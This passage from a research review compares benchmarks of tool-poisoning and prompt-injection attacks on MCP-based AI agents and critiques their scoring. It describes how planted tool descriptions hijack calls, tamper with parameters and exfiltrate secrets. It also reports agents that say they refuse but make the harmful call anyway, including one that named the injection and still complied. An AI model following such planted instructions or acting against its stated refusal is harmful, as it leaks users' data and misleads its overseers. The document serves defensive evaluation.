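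The rule for what counts as a successful attack is easy to get wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier test of four small open models. Attacks had seemed to work only when the tool information was poisoned, but their grading software could record an attack only in cases labelled as poisoned. The same harmless behaviour therefore counted as an attack in poisoned cases but not in clean ones. When they graded behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks or attempts turned out to be harmless completions of the user's task, leaving three leaks of protected data and one unauthorised message.

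The 10,200 runs also contained only 180 distinct requests. The rest were repeats, which added no information because the models always chose the likeliest next word and so produced identical output each time.

### Planted descriptions among real tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025; AAAI 2026) is a large benchmark of tool poisoning built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. For each server, the researchers had language models draft user requests and poisoned tools, then checked the results by hand. They report 1,348 cases in total, but their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

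- In explicit function hijacking, the user asks for something the planted tool appears to offer, and its description sends the agent to a more powerful tool instead.
- In implicit function hijacking, the planted tool poses as a background process, and its description adds a harmful step to an ordinary action such as creating a file.
- In parameter tampering, the description changes an argument in a legitimate call, as Dana's converter did with the email address.

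In all three, a legitimate tool does the damage, and the planted tool never has to run. The researchers put the planted description in the model's context alongside the server's real ones, sent the user's request, and scored the tool call the model produced. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool in the way the planted description specified.

The study covered 20 agents built on 16 models, because four Qwen3 models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Phi-4 at 70.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest rate, 5.1%. Parameter tampering worked best, at 46.7% on average, probably because the rest of the call matches what the user asked for.

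The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing safety training is ineffective against these attacks. But the refusal rate is a poor measure of resistance here, because a model that ignores the planted text and does the user's task is also safe, and this was the most common way for an attack to fail.

In 18.9% of failed attacks, the agent still did something unsafe by calling the planted tool itself. The benchmark counts these calls as failures because the attack was supposed to stay hidden behind a legitimate tool. If that share holds for all 20 agents, counting them as successes would raise the average success rate from 36.5% to about 48%.

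Wang and colleagues also report that more capable models were often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate of each Qwen3 model by 22 to 35 percentage points, which is good evidence for the claim. The evidence from model size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8% for the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

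Small choices in the benchmark also affect the score. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) ran 203 of the MCPTox cases on newer models. They had to write their own scorer because the public release includes only labels. Attacks succeeded in 32.0% of runs on GPT-5-mini and 9.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers gave each planted tool a threatening name and changed nothing else, the rates fell by 11.0 and 4.1 percentage points.

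A neutral name of similar length and form lowered the rate by 8.5 points on GPT-5-mini, so the threatening words account for little of the drop. A benchmark usually tests only one name, but an attacker can choose whichever works best.

### Why old attack texts failed

Before MCPTox, most tests of indirect prompt injection, such as the 2024 benchmark InjecAgent, put the hostile text in a tool's results. Wang and colleagues moved InjecAgent's attack texts into tool descriptions and tried them on Qwen3-8b.

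| Qwen3-8b | InjecAgent texts in descriptions | MCPTox cases |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.1% | 41.8% |
| Without reasoning | 0.0% | 14.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that position explains much of the gap. A tool's result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, whereas a description is one of many read at the start. InjecAgent's texts are also commands that don't specify when they apply. Such a command can work in a result, but in a description the model has no cue to act on it. They didn't test these explanations separately, and they used only one model and one older benchmark, so the gap could be smaller with other models or benchmarks.

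The result still shows a risk in reusing old tests. A company that pasted InjecAgent's texts into tool descriptions would have given Qwen3-8b an almost perfect score, although the same model with reasoning failed about 42% of the cases written for descriptions. An attack success rate near zero can mean that the model resisted the attack or that the attack was unsuited to tool descriptions. To tell which, a tester can include some attacks that were written for descriptions and have already misled a similar model. If those succeed and the old ones fail, the old texts are unsuited to descriptions.

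### Weighing security against performance

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) covers more of the tool-use process than MCPTox does. It has 12 types of attack. Some use a tool's name or description to influence the agent's planning, some use an unnecessary parameter to extract information, and others use false results. Seven of the 12 are combinations.

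The agent works on one of 65 tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, using tools that really run. For most attacks, the researchers then inspect the workspace for changes, such as a different phone number in a file.

Across ten models, the average attack success rate was 40.35%. The highest average for a single model was 60.94%, for DeepSeek-V3.1. (The paper's introduction mentions a peak of 75.83%, which doesn't match its table of results.) Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, but it also completed only about a third of the users' tasks. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues calculate net resilient performance (NRP):

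NRP = share of user tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

| Model | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.9% | 86.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 84.3% | 53.0% |

By this measure, GPT-5 did best of the ten, and Llama's apparent safety looks more like an inability to do the tasks. But the formula multiplies two overall rates, so it doesn't measure how often an agent completes its task and resists the attack in the same run. Suppose an agent completes its task in half of the runs and the attack succeeds in half, which gives an NRP of 25%. Half of the runs are both safe and useful if the agent completes its task only when the attack fails, but none are if it does so only when the attack succeeds. The task completion rate also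 leaves out four types of attack in which the hostile tool makes the task impossible, although those four still count towards the attack success rate.

The average gives equal weight to very different harms. In three of the 12 types, an attack succeeds if the model gives its own name to a tool that doesn't need it, which is trivial compared with changing someone's files or shutting down a program. GPT-5 gave its name in 75% to 99% of these cases, and without the three types its average would fall from 37.2% to about 21%.

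### Attacks on the rest of the system

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, test the setup around the model as well. They sort 17 types of attack by whether they target the client, protocol, server or host. The February 2026 version covers Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI setup with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 on its default settings. The researchers tried each applicable attack 15 times.

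| Target of attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Attacks on the protocol always succeeded. Attacks through the server succeeded more often than those on the client in Claude Desktop and the OpenAI setup, but not in Cursor. Yang and colleagues think the client rates are lower because developers increasingly train models to refuse the kinds of messages these attacks use. Their client test called "prompt injection" puts the hostile text in the user's own message, so it is closer to misuse than to hijacking. Claude Desktop refused all 15 attempts, but with so few attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 20%.

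The 100% figure for the protocol comes from just two attacks, traffic interception and DNS rebinding. Both depend on whether the software encrypts its connections and checks who is calling, so all 15 tries were bound to have the same result. Ordinary network security could change that result, but a better model wouldn't.

Some of the server results are also less alarming than they look. All three products revealed their full list of tools in every test of data exfiltration, but the user's message had asked for that list. In tests without that request, the responses varied.

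### Why the headline rates can't be ranked

Figures from MCPTox, MCP Security Bench and MCPSecBench don't show that attacks on the protocol are the most dangerous, because they measure different things. The 72.8% from MCPTox is one model's average for poisoned descriptions, the 60.9% from MCP Security Bench is another model's average for 12 types of attack, and the 100% from MCPSecBench describes network software. The benchmarks also differ in design.

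| | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | MCPSecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The model calls a legitimate tool as the planted text demands | The workspace changes as the attacker wanted, or the model reveals its name | A language model judges that the product's response matches the attacker's aim |
| Do tools really run? | The score doesn't require it | Yes | Yes |
| Does it measure performance on the user's task? | No | Yes, for eight of the 12 attack types | No |
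| Do attacks adapt to the target? | No | No | No |

Benchmarks can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. In MCPSecBench, "tool poisoning" succeeded in every attempt because the models chose a planted tool over a genuine one, whereas MCPTox counts a call to a planted tool as a failed attack.

The same problem arises when an agent tries to follow harmful instructions but fails. In MCPSecBench's test of instructions hidden in a file, the OpenAI setup had an attack success rate and a refusal rate of 0%. Yang and colleagues explain that it tried to carry out the instructions but ran into file errors. A benchmark that scored only the model's tool calls could have recorded an attack success rate near 100%.

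Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 61.8% in MCPTox but 2.6% when MCP Security Bench put instructions in a tool's description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 34.3% in MCPTox but 89.3% in the benchmark from *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 32 cases of poisoned descriptions. That benchmark has a stricter rule for success than MCPTox, since it requires evidence of actual harm inside an isolated test environment, so the higher rate probably comes from the attack texts, the tasks or the host.

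The same attacks can have different measured success rates depending on how they are scored. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on four models and scored them in two ways. The average success rate was 76.7% when a program checked the record of each run for specific events, and 83.3% when a language model judged the outcome. For Grok 4.3, the gap was 13.3 points. These estimates are rough because each model had only 30 runs per method.

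None of the three main benchmarks rewrites an attack after it fails. MCPTox tailors its attack texts to each server's tools but not to the model's responses, and MCP Security Bench inserts its malicious instructions into fixed templates. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist attackers who keep revising their text, or automated rewriting like that in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment.

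Newer models have also superseded the ones in all three benchmarks. In COPEX, published in October 2026, average attack success rates ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5 at 67.5%. Comparing these figures with the 2025 ones can't show whether models have improved, because the attacks and scoring also changed. COPEX keeps the surrounding software the same, so its nine models can be compared fairly with one another. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) instead varies that software, testing 18 models in up to twelve frameworks in July 2026.

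## Whether the model, the framework or the protocol makes the difference

When a poisoned description fails to mislead an agent, the model may have ignored it, or the software around the model may have stopped the call. In many agents that software is a framework, a library that reads the tool lists from MCP servers, passes them to the model and runs the calls the model returns. A benchmark that tests every model in the same setup can't distinguish between these two explanations. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, published in November 2026 by Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, tests the same attacks on the same models in many frameworks.

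### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

The study covers 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 combinations, or cells. One of the 12 frameworks is a baseline, OpenAI's API with no framework on top. The models came from nine companies and ran from 22 to 24 July 2026.

In each cell, the agent connected to two MCP servers. The benign one offered five working tools for handling files and making web requests. The malicious one supplied the poisoned text. In 26 scenarios this text was in a tool's description, and in the rest it was mostly elsewhere, such as in parameter descriptions and results. The agent's workspace held a file with a made-up secret. A decoy web server stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request it received. The user always asked for something harmless.

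Shaikh and Montaruli counted a cell as vulnerable if the decoy logged a request, or if the agent read the planted file or issued a call containing the secret or the decoy's address. They left out 237 cells that ended in errors and 268 they skipped, mostly because four frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5. That left 9,215 scored cells.

| What happened | Cells | Share of the 9,215 scored cells |
|---|---|---|
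| The cell counted as vulnerable | 2,113 | 22.9% |
| The decoy server logged a request | 742 | 8.1% |
| The logged request contained the secret | 255 | 2.8% |

The drop from 22.9% to 8.1% comes mainly from the design of the test, not from attacks failing at the last step. Only the honest server's two web tools could reach the decoy. In 1,067 of the 1,371 vulnerable cells without a logged request, the agent put the decoy's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and returned a canned reply without contacting anything. In another 290 cells, the agent read the planted file, which doesn't use the network. In the last 14, the agent called tools that the scenario had ruled out.

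The 2.8% probably underestimates theft. A real malicious server doesn't need a web request, because its owner already receives whatever the agent puts in a call to it, as with the adding tool in Invariant Labs' Cursor experiment. The 22.9% is too high, since a call could contain the decoy's address without the secret. If all 1,067 calls had carried the secret, the attacker would have received it in 1,322 cells, or 14.3%. The true figure is probably between 2.8% and 14.3%.

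### Differences between models

The overall rate describes no particular model. Here are ten of the 18:

| Model, July 2026 | Vulnerable cells | Scored cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
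| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Neither a model's age nor its size explains the ranking. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Mistral's small 14-billion-parameter model also had a lower rate (34.3%) than Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company invests in alignment, which is plausible, but they had no measure of investment to test this.

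Some of the low rates may reflect agents that rarely called tools rather than agents that resisted the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't run the tasks without poisoning, so they can't tell how often each agent could do its job. DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate was identical in nine different setups, as was that of Gemma 3 27B, which scored 4.1% overall. The results would look the same if those two models hardly ever called a tool in those setups.

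In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), planted text succeeded in 60% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and in none of 20 trials on Claude Haiku. But in nine of those 20, Haiku never called the tool that would have delivered the text, so it resisted the attack in only 11.

Shaikh and Montaruli also found that in four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten vulnerable cells, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then issued the call the attacker wanted anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but a grader who read only the model's words could have recorded all four as refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent, with 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in only 17 of the 453 cells where it resisted, and in the rest it mostly seems to have continued with the user's task.

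### Why three frameworks stood apart

Averaged over all the models, nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the plain OpenAI interface with no framework, at 25.3%, so the eight frameworks made almost no difference on average. If all nine had the same true rate, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 91% of the time.

The other three differed for reasons that had nothing to do with detecting attacks.

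- **AG2 (4.6%).** The component that runs AG2's tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request that the poisoned text asked for. The models still produced the malicious calls, so a developer who changed that component could lose the protection.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6%).** This framework refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused an honest tool's name, so 250 cells ended before the model read anything, and the researchers scored them as resistant. Without those cells, 123 of 492 were vulnerable, or 25.0%, which puts Pydantic AI inside the main group.
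- **smolagents (34.4%).** Here the model writes Python code that calls the tools, instead of producing structured calls. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on structured tool definitions carries over poorly to code, though they didn't test this separately.

Shaikh and Montaruli's connecting code made some frameworks look more alike than they are. Without it, LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents would have failed or dropped a tool when two tools shared a name. To let the tests run, the code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious version. This was a reasonable way to test how the models respond, but it removed a possible accidental defence from four of the nine setups in the main group, while Pydantic AI kept its version of that defence and was credited for it.

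Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none checked tool descriptions for hostile text. This finding doesn't depend on the attack success rates and is the best-supported part of the study.

### Does all the resistance come from the model?

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that "all observed resistance is model-level", but the accidental protection in AG2 and Pydantic AI is an exception. Another is the content filter run by Claude Fable 5's provider, which is separate from both the model and the framework. In 68 cells, it refused the request before the model produced any output. The researchers excluded those cells as errors, so the filter doesn't account for the 0.4%.

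The main objection is that averages can hide opposite effects, such as a framework making one model safer and another less safe. The gap between a model's highest and lowest results across the nine similar setups had a median of 10.2 percentage points, and ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 to 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

The median gap of 10.2 points between the highest and lowest frameworks is weak evidence that the framework matters for a typical model, because chance could account for much of it. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole study, 6.5% of cells had a different verdict, or about three of the 45 cells for each pairing of model and framework. If those changes were random, nine identical frameworks would typically still show a gap of about eight points. Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 36.5 points is much harder to explain by chance.

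The study also gave every model the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. This made the comparison cleaner but removed one of the main ways software influences a model, since finished products have their own long system prompts. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested such products with one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and a tool description that had changed to request an extra call. The model made the call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode, although it had the altered description and the necessary tools in both.

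*AgentCanary* (2026), a broader security benchmark, also found similar averages across frameworks but large differences for individual models. It ran eight models in three frameworks and scored each from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer. The averages were 51.8 for OpenClaw, 50.4 for Hermes and 52.3 for NanoClaw. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 rose from 62.3 to 71.7. The score also counts completion of the user's task, so these differences don't reflect security alone. DeepSeek scored lower in Hermes partly because stricter tool permissions left more of its runs unfinished.

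*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) goes further and concludes that the design of the surrounding software influenced robustness most for most of the agents tested. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the design of complete agents can vary more than that of bare frameworks. A bare framework mostly passes text along, while a complete agent can also add instructions, isolate tools and block calls.

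Rankings of finished products are hard to interpret because the products often run different models. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) found Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure of the clients it tested and Cursor the most vulnerable. In the seven-client test from November 2025 described in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Claude Desktop ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor used several models on its default setting. A difference between Claude Desktop and Cursor could therefore come from either the client or the model.

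The evidence supports a weaker claim than Shaikh and Montaruli's. When frameworks pass text along and use the same system prompt, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of framework. But the same model can behave very differently once a product adds its own instructions and limits.

### Have the models seen these attacks before?

Even when the model itself resists an attack, that resistance may be limited to familiar attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, some public since at least April 2025, and acknowledge that newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. Such training can teach a model to ignore those attacks without teaching it to track who made each request.

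Exposure to old attacks can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Large 3 did no better than Mistral Large 2. Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's recent models resist attacks beyond this one set of scenarios. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a separate prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and it extends Mythos 5's results to Fable 5.

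Attacks that adapt to their target would be a better test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that an automated attacker revised after each failure. Across several defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with revised ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that testing with fixed attack texts makes many defences look more effective than they are. Neither result shows what would happen to Claude Fable 5, but both are good reasons not to treat 0.4% as its failure rate against a determined attacker.

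### MCP compared with directly wired tools

Every condition in Shaikh and Montaruli's study used MCP, so their results can't show whether the protocol itself adds risk. That requires running the same attacks with and without MCP, as Maloyan and Namiot did in 847 scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, both benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions, and wrote 137 new ones for features specific to MCP. Without MCP, the agent called equivalent tools directly as ordinary functions.

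| Type of attack | Directly wired tools | MCP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Altered tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack that spreads between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Prompt sent through sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | — |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

One study reports that MCP doubles the overall attack success rate. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, and much newer models could have different rates both with and without MCP. The sampling attacks also matter less since the July 2026 revision of the protocol restricted sampling.

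The paper's figures aren't entirely consistent. Maloyan and Namiot state that MCP raises attack success by 23–41%, but the differences in their table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The overall figure for directly wired tools is the plain average of its three rows, but the overall figure for MCP doesn't match the average of its rows, which is 53.7% for the same three or 57.1% with sampling included.

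Weighting the attack types differently doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Any mix of the three shared types that produces 26.4% for directly wired tools gives at least 53.4% for MCP, and adding sampling raises the MCP rate further. The two overall rates must therefore average different mixes of attacks or contain an error. The discrepancy is small compared with the 26-point gap, but comparing individual rows is safer than comparing the totals.

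A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't explain why the protocol would have this effect. Maloyan and Namiot kept the tools' functions, the hostile text and the prompting the same. A model receives only the text that the host puts in its context, not the protocol itself, and MCP hosts commonly pass tools to the model through the same function-calling interface that directly wired tools use. If the context was identical in both conditions, the model should have behaved the same apart from random variation. So either the MCP version changed the context, perhaps by rearranging or relabelling the hostile text, or the software around the model handled the calls differently.

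Changing only where a malicious instruction appears could produce a difference this large. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed the same instruction in either a tool's description or its output. On five models trained specifically for tool use, the attack succeeded 53.3% of the time when the instruction was in the description and 6.7% when it was in the output. The tests used plain function calling and only imitated MCP's format, so the protocol can't have caused the gap.

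### More servers, more risk

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of servers in a session, with one under the attacker's control.

| | One server | Two servers | Three servers | Five servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that also affected another server's operations | — | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

Each additional server cut the attack's failure rate by about a fifth. The attack failed 52.2% of the time with one server and 41.6% with two, and the results for three and five servers fit the same pattern. The rate would fall this way if each new server gave the attacker another independent chance of about 20% to succeed.

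The rise makes sense because few servers meet all three conditions for cross-tool exfiltration alone. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers (27.2%) had at least one tool that could meet one of the conditions, but only two servers had tools that could meet all three. An attacker therefore usually needs the user to have connected more than one server.

The number of servers may matter less than what they can do. A second server that sends messages could supply the last capability an attack needs, while one that converts units might add only its own tool descriptions. Maloyan and Namiot's figures don't separate the effect of adding servers from the effect of adding capabilities. There is also no matching series for directly wired tools. An agent with the same tools built in could become more exposed at the same rate. If so, the rise would come from combining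 tools, whatever protocol connects them, and MCP would contribute only indirectly, by making it easy for users to add another server.

### A study that found the opposite order

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared function calling with MCP in 3,250 scenarios on seven models, including o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. It found MCP safer overall, with an attack success rate of 62.59%, compared with 73.5% for function calling. The result depends on which attacks the study included.

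| Target of attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through hostile text | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

The overall rates match the simple averages of the two rows above them, to within rounding. If attacks on the model made up more than about 77% of the mix, MCP would have the worse overall rate. The attacks on the surrounding software include malformed data and tampering with the traffic between an agent and its tools. Tampering with that traffic requires a much stronger position than writing a tool description or a calendar invitation.

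For hostile text, Gasmi and colleagues agree with Maloyan and Namiot that attacks succeed more often with MCP, but their gap is only about nine points. Even that gap is uncertain, because they report two conflicting sets of success rates for simple attacks. One set is 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP. The other is 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. They scored the attacks with a language model, DeepSeek-R1, whose verdicts agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300 cases, but that doesn't explain the conflict. The study therefore can't settle whether MCP makes hostile text more effective.

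### What a decisive comparison would need

A better experiment would compare MCP with directly wired tools using one dated version of a model and the same user requests, system prompt, tools and permissions. The hostile text would be identical and appear in the same position in the context, as in Syed and Yasaei's design. The testers would save the complete context before every model call, so that anyone could check what differed between the two conditions. They would apply one definition of success to both and include runs without an attack, to measure how often the agent completes its task and whether it makes the harmful call anyway.

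The test would also need about 1,250 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 25% and 30%. Repeating the comparison in several finished agents would show whether the result depends on the host. Adding servers in equal numbers to both conditions would separate the effect of MCP from the effect of having more tools.

If the saved contexts were identical and the host treated the calls in the same way, MCP should not change how often an attack succeeds. That still wouldn't make MCP as safe as directly wired tools. The experiment plants the hostile text in both conditions, but in real use developers who wire in tools directly usually write the descriptions themselves, while MCP users accept descriptions from strangers. The protocol's largest effect may be on how often hostile text reaches a model. Measuring that would require records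 from deployed agents, because a laboratory test fixes the number of attacks in advance.

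## Whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls

Developers usually publish how often a model refuses harmful requests in chat, and a company that builds an agent on the model may want to rely on that result. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether models refuse the same requests when they have tools, and their data provide some evidence on whether the safest model in chat is also the safest agent. They have hardly tested whether chat results predict resistance to hostile third-party text in a tool's description or results, which is the main danger with MCP.

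### The first comparisons

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 on the same 100 harmful tasks in two forms. In chat, the model only had to write something, such as a deceptive email. As a browser agent, it had to carry out the task on a website, usually a mock one. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the tasks in chat and 74 as an agent.

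The paper is better known for finding that the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 behaviours after the researchers rewrote the tasks it had refused. The chat test used plain requests, so the fair comparison is between 12 in chat and 74 for the agent. The drop in refusals also depended heavily on the model. On plain requests, the GPT-4 Turbo agent attempted 67 tasks, but the Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 agents attempted only 11 and 10.

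Kumar and colleagues checked two possible causes. They put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, which weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also gave the models dummy tools, and the models refused about as reliably as without them. The large drop in refusals appeared only in the complete agent, which combined a browser, page contents and a record of earlier actions.

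In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks that need several calls to simulated tools. For a side comparison, they rewrote some of the tasks so that a chat reply was enough.

| Model, 2024 | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
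| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |

The paper mentions 76 tasks, but 76 tasks can't produce a rate of 72.7%. All eight rates fit a total of 44. If there were 44 tasks, each Claude model refused three more in chat than as an agent, and only GPT-4o's difference of ten is large. The agents' standard instructions were also to call all necessary tools and not to ask the user questions, which may have discouraged refusals. With an added instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the main benchmark rose from 48.9% to 82.6%.

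*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two more comparisons with the same result. In one, a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. In the other, putting models inside coding agents made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also decline a request in its reply and still make the harmful call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mind the GAP*. In February 2026 they ran six models as assistants in six regulated settings, such as a law firm and a drug trial, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 were hostile, meaning the user asked for restricted data, often with a cover story such as an emergency or a claim of authority. The rest were legitimate requests that served as a check.

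They scored each run on four measures:

- **Text safety:** the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data.
- **Tool-call safety:** the model attempted no forbidden call at any point in the run.
- **Divergence:** the text is safe, but the model attempted a forbidden call.
- **Leak:** the model attempted a forbidden call, and its final message contains personal data.

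GPT-5.2 diverged most, under a system prompt that encouraged tool use. The figures marked "about" in this table come from the study's rounded percentages.

| GPT-5.2, February 2026 | Attempted a forbidden call | Attempted none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 211 | 55 | 266 |
| Any other text | about 425 | about 65 | about 490 |
| Total | about 635 | about 120 | about 755 |

GPT-5.2 diverged in 211 runs, or 28% of all the hostile runs in this condition. Only 266 runs had safe text, so after a refusal the agent still attempted the call 79.3% of the time. Without a refusal, the rate was about 87%, which means GPT-5.2's refusals revealed very little about its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals were much more informative. Under the same prompt, it attempted a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs with safe text and in roughly half of the others.

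Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored the text only after all the tool calls had finished. A model could therefore look up a patient's record and then decline to share it, and that run would count as divergent even though the user never received the record. Whether this matters depends on the tool, because a late refusal can still keep a record private but can't reverse a payment.

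Some of the divergence also seems to come from the study's own safeguards. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. A model whose call has just failed will naturally tell the user it can't help, and the scoring program counted mentions of policy as refusals. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 divergent runs, of which 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking, so the divergence rate was almost twice as high with blocking. The 79.3% figure, which pools all the runs, probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 would contradict itself in an agent without such software.

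The study had no separate chat test, although the paper's title claims that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls. The study scored the text and actions of the same run, with tools available throughout. It therefore measured whether an agent's words match its actions, and it can't show whether the model would have refused the request in chat.

### When safety comes from not using tools

Under the neutral system prompt, the share of hostile runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80%. Most of the variation came from how often the models used tools at all, since a model that never calls a tool can't make a forbidden call.

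| Model, February 2026 | No forbidden call | No tool call of any kind | No forbidden call, among runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

Claude's 80% is made up of the 74% of runs in which it made no tool calls and about a quarter of the 26% in which it did. When Cartagena and Teixeira excluded the runs without tool calls, the range across models narrowed to 11–24%.

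The narrower range doesn't prove that the models are equally safe. A model that detects a harmful request will often refuse without calling a tool, so dropping those runs removes many of its correct refusals. In most of the remaining runs, the model had already started to comply.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, separated refusal from a general reluctance to use tools. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, then asked each model either to summarise the page or to use it for something harmful. The models called the tool for 95–100% of the summary requests but for 8–90% of the harmful ones, so the purpose of the request affected whether they called it.

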